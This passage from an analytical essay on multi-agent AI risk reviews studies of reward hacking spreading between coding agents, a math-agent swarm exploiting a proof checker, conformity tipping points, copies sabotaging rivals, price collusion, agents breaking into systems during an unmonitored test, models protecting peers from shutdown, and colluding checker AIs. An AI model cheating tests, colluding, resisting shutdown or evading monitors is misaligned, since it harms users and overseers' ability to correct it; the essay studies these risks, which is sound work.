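Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models depends on the setting. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then showed the small models' work to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in about 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

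Hu and colleagues also studied when cheating grows as work passes from agent to agent. In a simplified version of their calculation, each agent studies k earlier solutions that passed the tests. A small fraction x of these are cheats, so the agent has about a kx chance of seeing one. Let θ be the chance that it then copies the cheat, and u the chance that it would otherwise solve the problem honestly. The next set of passing solutions contains about kxθ cheats for every u honest ones, so the fraction of cheats is multiplied by about kθ/u. Cheating spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less.

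Suppose k is 5 and θ is 0.1. If agents can honestly solve 80% of their problems, kθ/u is about 0.6 and the cheating dies out. If they can solve only 30%, the ratio is about 1.7 and the cheating spreads. A group could therefore behave well for months and start cheating when it receives harder work, even though none of its members has changed. The experiments fit this pattern, since honest solutions usually diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains of agents and grew in some.

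Cheating in a group can look like a leap in ability. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). According to Import AI, they gave 71 mathematics problems, including unsolved conjectures, to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them not to cheat. The agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. To anyone watching only the score, the group would have seemed to be solving problems nearly twice as fast.

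Of the agents, 9% readily exploited the flaw, 5% hesitated and then joined in, 24% objected, and 62% never noticed it. The 14% who exploited it were enough to spoil the group's results. Objectors filed bug reports, and one stopped work in protest, but nobody was reading the reports at the time and the agents couldn't remove false proofs. The case had no comparison group of isolated agents, so it can't show how much working together contributed to the cheating.

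### Conformity and tipping points

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group can hold a position that its members would not normally choose. The study used nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels and cats against dogs. In the main experiments, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions in a pair. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose its own. It had no memory of earlier choices and saw no arguments.

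Let m be the balance of opinion, which is 1 if everyone supports opinion A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all models and opinions, an agent's chance of choosing A was close to this formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference for A. Physicists use the same formula to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

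Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, so the agents slightly prefer A. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so A gains support. If 45% of the group supports A, an agent chooses it 50% of the time, and A still gains. But if only 25% supports A, an agent chooses it 17% of the time, and A loses support. The tipping point is about 40%, where an agent's chance of choosing A equals A's current share. If a group starts below that point, support for A falls to about 3.5%, even though every agent slightly prefers A.

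A group can get stuck like this only if conformity is strong compared with preference. In the model, β must be greater than 1 and the size of h must be less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 2, the limit is about 0.27. If h were 0.3, the group would return to A even after everyone had switched to B.

Newcomers can push a group past its tipping point. In the example with h at 0.1, suppose nearly all of 100 ordinary agents support A, and newcomers arrive who will always support B. As the number of newcomers rises to 28, support for A among the ordinary agents falls gradually to about 80%. With one or two more newcomers, it collapses. Support doesn't recover when the newcomers leave, because each ordinary agent now sees a large majority for B.

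De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and permanently reversed its opinion on how to classify gender. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family.

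This matters for the argument that gradual progress gives people warning. Each agent here responds smoothly to small changes in the balance of opinion, but the group can switch abruptly. A developer who tested only individual agents would see no sign of a tipping point. But De Marzo and colleagues could predict roughly where the tipping points were from the measured values of β and h. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that such changes become more predictable as populations grow from 100 to 10,000 agents. Developers could therefore look for tipping points before deploying a large group.

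*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction between agents could strengthen the biases of individual models, override them or create new ones. It also found that the effect of adding agents on what a group came to prefer differed from model to model.

De Marzo and colleagues use the word "misaligned" in an unusual sense, for a group that departs from the opinion it would have reached from an even split, whether or not its developers want that opinion. A group that switches from cats to dogs can therefore count as misaligned without being dangerous. The agents also had no task to perform, so the experiment couldn't reveal a gain in ability. The researchers kept the models' reasoning off or to a minimum, and agents that can think about an opinion, or ask others why they hold it, might conform less.

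### Goals that spread and goals that clash

Soares's argument needs a system that pursues a goal, but an agent can copy a cheat or an opinion without acquiring a goal. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether goals can also spread in *Mind Viruses*. They used an AI model to write instructions for an agent to hold a belief and try to pass it on, and improved the instructions over many rounds. They then placed one of these agents in a programming team of six. Some of the beliefs were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans.

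Agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted the belief in AI supremacy, and in one run the team abandoned its work to pursue it. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues considered the risk real but limited for now.

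Even copies of one model may work against each other when given different instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Copies of every model tested sabotaged their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts. Mythos 5 copies eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

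Agents with opposed interests can also cooperate at other people's expense. In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents act as sellers and told each to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's public prices to the penny when they didn't. This takes more than one seller, so testing a single agent would not reveal it.

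A group can resist correction even if it has no goal of avoiding control. Kozobarich describes how Village agents imagined a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to mislead them and pointed to their logs, which only recorded their search. The agents later described the episode in their records as a time when they had trusted their shared experience over people in authority.

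### Do safe members make a safe group?

The Cooperative AI Foundation concluded in August 2026 that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that a group need not share the safety properties of its members. Shen and colleagues provide a clear example, which is enough to show that safe members don't guarantee a safe group, but not how often groups are less safe than their members. The small gaps for Opus 4.5 and the refusal of Opus 5.5 to copy cheats suggest that this depends heavily on the model.

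The foundation also warns of "sudden turns" by large groups. A harmful idea might pass from agent to agent, or many agents might encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a company's code. None of them would need a hidden goal beforehand. Copies of a model often respond alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a project branch. If copies are this similar, a developer may learn little more from testing 30 of them in one situation than from testing one.

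Something like a sudden turn happened outside a planned experiment in mid-2026. OpenAI agents taking a security test contacted one another without permission, and some broke into another company's systems. Pappu and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents communicated this way. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, agents used techniques others had shared and cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, so contact seems to have increased both their ability and their misconduct.

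However, an agent was unlikely to find the channel unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test. The group also kept to the modest goal of getting the test answers. Once people understood what had happened, OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

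### Which changes have occurred together?

| Case | Did ability rise? | Did alignment get worse? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pappu and colleagues: reasoning teams | Yes | Not measured | No jump found |
| Kim and colleagues: teams on six sets of tasks | On some tasks; it fell on others | Not measured | No jump found |
| Shen and colleagues: AI organizations | Business scores rose, perhaps because ethics fell | Yes, for some models | Not tested |
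| Vaid: cheating on code | No sign of it | Yes, for most models | In individuals, but not across networks |
| DeepMind's mathematics agents | Only in appearance | Yes, in 14% of agents | Yes, within 27 minutes |
| De Marzo and colleagues: opinions | Not tested | Groups reversed their usual opinions | Yes, at a tipping point |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues: spreading beliefs | Not tested | Yes, for some models | Not tested |
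| OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

Researchers have seen groups gain ability and have seen alignment get worse in groups, sometimes within minutes. They have not seen a group's general ability jump, let alone seen such a jump break its alignment. The sudden failures came from copying and conformity, which need no new ability. Soares expected alignment to fail because a more capable system has new ways to resist control, and only the OpenAI incident resembles that even slightly.

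The evidence is missing partly because of how the experiments were designed. Pappu and colleagues measured ability without alignment, and Vaid's networks had no task on which a group could honestly outperform its members. Shen and colleagues came closest to a direct test by measuring both ability and alignment in organizations of 3 to 16 agents. Size made little difference, which is weak evidence against a threshold in that range but not evidence about groups of thousands. A better test would connect the same agents in larger and larger groups. At each size, researchers would measure what the group can do on tasks where cheating is impossible, and whether it still stops when people tell it to.

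## Would other AI systems hold back one that turned?

In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, about a quarter of the agents objected to the cheating but had no way to undo it. AI systems with more power to act might be able to stop one that made a sharp left turn. If several AIs are about equally capable and most of them would oppose a takeover, a single AI has little chance of overpowering the world, because it would have to defeat the other AIs as well as humanity. Soares addressed a version of this objection in which a state has a slightly weaker AI. The objection is stronger when the leading AI is only slightly ahead, but it also depends on what the other AIs can do and whose side they take.

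### Defences that must be ready in time

Kulveit proposed this kind of balance as a goal in the comments on *Continuity Assumptions*. He wanted to drop Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He preferred a path on which "no single AI can kill everyone" at any point, rather than one where people build an AI that could and rely on it to be nice. No single AI could do that in 2022, so people would have to keep it that way as AI improved. He didn't think this would limit progress, since an economy can keep growing without anyone owning all of it.

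Byrnes wanted the same thing but doubted that it was realistic. People and their AIs would need a defence against microscopic robots before an out-of-control AI could build them. They would also need to stop such an AI from tricking or hacking humanity into nuclear war, releasing plagues, disabling the power grid, wrecking ecosystems, taking over military hardware or winning an information war. Byrnes thought people could probably survive a gap in any one of these defences except the one against microscopic robots, but not gaps in two or three.

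Suppose each of the seven defences has a 90% chance of being ready in time, independently of the others. The chance that the robot defence fails, or that at least two defences fail, is about 20%. If each defence has only an 80% chance, the figure is 48%.

Byrnes gave several reasons to expect gaps in the defences. Some attacks may be easier than the defences against them. Many defences require countries to cooperate, and to pay now for protection against threats that may never arrive. The defenders also have to trust their own AIs, a concern that wouldn't hold back an out-of-control AI. To protect nuclear weapons from hacking, for example, a military might have to give an AI access to the computers that control them, and Byrnes didn't expect any military to do so.

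The law may also restrain the defenders. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that good AIs will stop bad ones. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the owners of a good AI must obey the law, so they may not be allowed to use it against a bad one. A company's AI might be able to stop an attack by breaking into a rival's data centre, but the company would be liable for the break-in. Governments could authorize such action, so the law is mainly a problem if the attack is faster than the authorization.

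The same essay gives a reason to expect early warnings. Developers replace their models every few months, and a misaligned model that expects deletion may prefer a poor chance of taking over to no chance. It would then rebel while other AIs and people could still defeat it. This incentive disappears if the model expects its successor to share its goals, because it can leave the takeover to the successor.

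In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) thought an abrupt AI coup was quite possible. But he expected slightly weaker AIs to come first, as he did in his essay on takeoff. He thought these weaker AIs would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have transformed human research before any AI could invent a decisive weapon. If they were aligned, they would also have improved alignment methods and left fewer easy gains for a misaligned AI. His argument is therefore stronger against a single winner than against disaster.

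### Ten systems, one flaw

Other AIs can't hold back one that turns if they all turn together. Suppose ten developers each have a system with a 10% chance of making a sharp left turn. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one system turns (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but a one in ten billion chance that all ten do (0.1¹⁰). The chance that half or more turn is about 1 in 600, so the systems that turn would nearly always be outnumbered.

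If the whole risk comes from one shared flaw, the chance that all ten turn rises to 10%, and none is left to resist, as in the earlier example of five developers. Even a small shared risk removes most of the protection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a common flaw turns every system, and the rest of each system's 10% risk is independent:

| Source of each system's 10% risk | At least one turns | All ten turn |
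|---|---|---|
| Entirely independent | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% from a shared flaw, the rest independent | 62% | about 1 in 100 |
| Entirely from a shared flaw | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Single systems fail at nearly the same rate in the first two rows, but a complete failure is 100 million times as likely in the second. The number of developers is therefore a poor measure of safety, especially while leading models share so much of their training.

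### Would misaligned AIs make a deal?

Even systems that turn separately, with different goals, might not oppose one another. In his 2022 list for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thought they would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't tell which promises it will keep.

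He applied this to plans in which one AI checks another's work. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs a microscopic machine, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design for its human operators. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to stay quiet. The designer could also hide the code for a new superintelligence inside the machine, written so that the checker can see that the superintelligence will divide the universe fairly.

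Suppose the checker values the whole universe at 1,000 and the operators offer it a reward worth 10 for exposing the plot. Its half-share would be worth 500, so it gains by colluding if it thinks it has more than a 2% chance of getting that share. If people would catch the plot nine times out of ten, the checker has to be more than 20% sure that the designer will keep its word. Better detection makes collusion harder, but a small reward is too little to outweigh half the universe. An AI with more modest goals might take the reward.

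Christiano thought Yudkowsky was applying a long-run possibility to the near future. Early powerful AIs will probably be messy, so they will have to judge one another mostly by behaviour, as people do. He also thought a good system of checks needn't depend on what the checker wants. Developers can use gradient descent to search for an AI that raises convincing objections to other AIs' proposals, and keep training it to do that. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the AIs want to cooperate and this kind of training fails.

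However, training might well fail in the case that matters. A checker trained to expose planted flaws has never dealt with a designer that can really offer it half the universe. Whether it would still object depends on how its training generalizes under distribution shift, as in Claim 2. If alignment fails to generalize in the way Soares expected, the trained checks may fail too.

According to *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, Hanson found it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system to defeat the checks that competition provides. But Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argued that AIs could ally against humans without merging or reading each other's code. Being able to negotiate with each other faster than with people may be enough.

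Ruthenis compared humanity to a pre-industrial tribe that two hostile colonial powers have discovered. The tribe offers to help one power against the other. That power meets its rival far more often than it meets the tribe, and hints about the offer come out in their bargaining. The rival then makes a counter-offer the tribe could never match, perhaps a concession in some other territory. The powers still hate each other, but they divide the land between them.

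A commenter replied that real colonial powers fought one another constantly and often had native allies. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, and the commenter thought their choice of allies was part of the reason. Ruthenis asked how often colonized peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides. The commenter also expected many AIs to be partly aligned with humans, which would give those AIs a shared goal and make people the natural centre of their coalition. This second argument is stronger because Ruthenis had assumed that no AI cared about people at all. But it works only if enough AIs stayed partly aligned, so a shared flaw would undermine it too.

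Another commenter proposed preventing AIs from negotiating. A fresh copy could handle each request, with no memory of earlier requests and no knowledge of who sent the current one. One copy might assess a hospital patient, and the next might check the design of a building. Developers can still build systems this way, but many now give their agents long tasks, lasting memory and ways to contact one another.

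Recent experiments offer some evidence about whether current models might side with humans or with another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), eight leading models acted to protect another AI from shutdown without being told to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a model that put another's weights on a different server when it thought nobody was watching. The article also cites a Google DeepMind finding that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of their task. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Fortune that her team's prompts had not mentioned protecting other models.

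That rules out the simplest explanation, but it doesn't show that the models had made a deal. They may have been imitating human loyalty. Their behavior is still evidence against any plan that relies on one AI to report another without testing whether it will.

### The production web

People could also lose control even if no AI turns. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their companies, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, trade more and more with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators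 lose the payment records that might have shown what was happening.

Meanwhile, people receive cheap goods and generous severance pay, so they can't easily prove in court that the companies have harmed them. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the factories, which are too well defended to shut down. The web gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

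Critch then changed the details. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of losing their customers, but the ending is the same. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. In a harmless example, a group is walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. Competition keeps the production web going in a similar way, so aligning or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't stop it.

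In a faster version, automated trading organizations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. Early in the second year, three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One gets ahead, but the three agree to divide the planet to avoid a conflict, and people die even though the organizations hold one another back.

Mutual restraint can even cause a disaster. Critch also imagined two countries that deter each other with automatic systems for detecting and answering an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Having people make the final decision doesn't help in his story, because they have instructions to retaliate and the system gives them false information.

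Christiano couldn't see why the owners in the production web would lose control. A company with an aligned AI could automate and trade as efficiently as any other, and its owners could still decide what to do with the profits. He concluded that the AIs in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way. Critch replied that the owners would give up control themselves. At first the automated chief executive consults the board, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to decide alone, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

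They also disagreed about how much looking after people would slow an AI system down. Christiano thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, while Critch thought that ignoring them could bring a real advantage early in a takeoff. Much depends on what looking after people involves. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year. If the other gives up one-hundredth of its growth for human welfare, it grows by 19.8% a year and is only 8% smaller after 50 years. If it instead waits for human approval and this halves its growth to 10%, its rival ends up 78 times as large. A company facing competition could therefore give up a little growth for human welfare far more easily than it could wait for human approval.

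### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a broader argument that covers governments and culture as well as the economy. They think these systems serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems have needed human work and thought. That need has kept the systems tied to human interests without anyone planning it. For example, a person can buy coffee because many others earn a living by growing, shipping and making it, and because the customer has money from a job too. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

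If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep employing people lose out to those that don't. Wages fall, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Workers and companies stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the change. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content. AI companies can also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, so people can't count on politics to protect them from these economic changes.

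Suppose an economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers still earn as much as before, so rising output could hide their loss of share, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither outcome requires a sudden gain in ability or a group of AIs plotting to take power. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent such disempowerment.

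Larsen objected in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that AIs aligned with particular people would compete on those people's behalf and give them any surplus they produced. This is a good reason to doubt that all humans would lose power while every AI remained aligned with someone, but it is less reassuring for people who own no AI. The owners would also need states to keep protecting their property, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that states would depend less and less on people.

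History provides no direct test of the argument, because every past economy and government has needed people. Regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, but an automated state that failed to meet them might survive.

The sharp left turn differs from these two accounts in how fast control is lost, whose goals cause the loss and when people can act:

| | Sharp left turn | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
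|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually sudden | Under two years in the fast version, longer in the others | Gradual, with no jump in ability |
| Location of the goal | In each AI that turns | In the companies' AIs, which competition pushes towards production | No AI needs a harmful goal; markets and states reward harmful results |
| Chance to intervene | Mostly before the turn | While people can still live without the companies | Over a long period, but people have less influence the longer they wait |

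A slower process gives people more time to respond, but it may never produce an event that prompts them to act. People would easily recognize an emergency if an AI refused to shut down, but they may see it as a success when a company replaces its last human manager with an AI.

### Is coordination a separate problem?

Byrnes treats coordination failures as a different problem from the sharp left turn. He thinks people could eliminate the turn by continually realigning AIs, if the AIs' concepts, powers and ways of thinking matched those of their supervisors at every step. He doubts that they would match, and thinks humanity might still die from coordination problems even if they did.

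It makes sense to define "sharp left turn" so that it excludes gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI's alignment generalizes perfectly, so a model that stays aligned in new situations is evidence against Claim 2 but not against gradual disempowerment. If the term covered both, almost any loss of human control would seem to confirm the hypothesis.

The production web is harder to classify. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that were trained when good business still meant serving customers. Once the companies no longer need customers, the same objectives have very different effects. This resembles the weak form of Claim 2 that human evolution supports, except that competition among many companies creates the new conditions.

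The two problems also make each other more likely, so anyone estimating the danger can't treat them as independent. Competition can lead developers to give up the close supervision that might have caught a turn, as the boards do in Critch's story. If an AI turns, the outcome depends on whether other AIs coordinate with people or with the AI that turned.

The remedy depends on whether replacing one AI with an aligned one would remove the danger. If it would, developers need better alignment. If a competitor would pose the same danger in its place, the competitors need an agreement that all of them will keep, though aligned AIs might help negotiate it.
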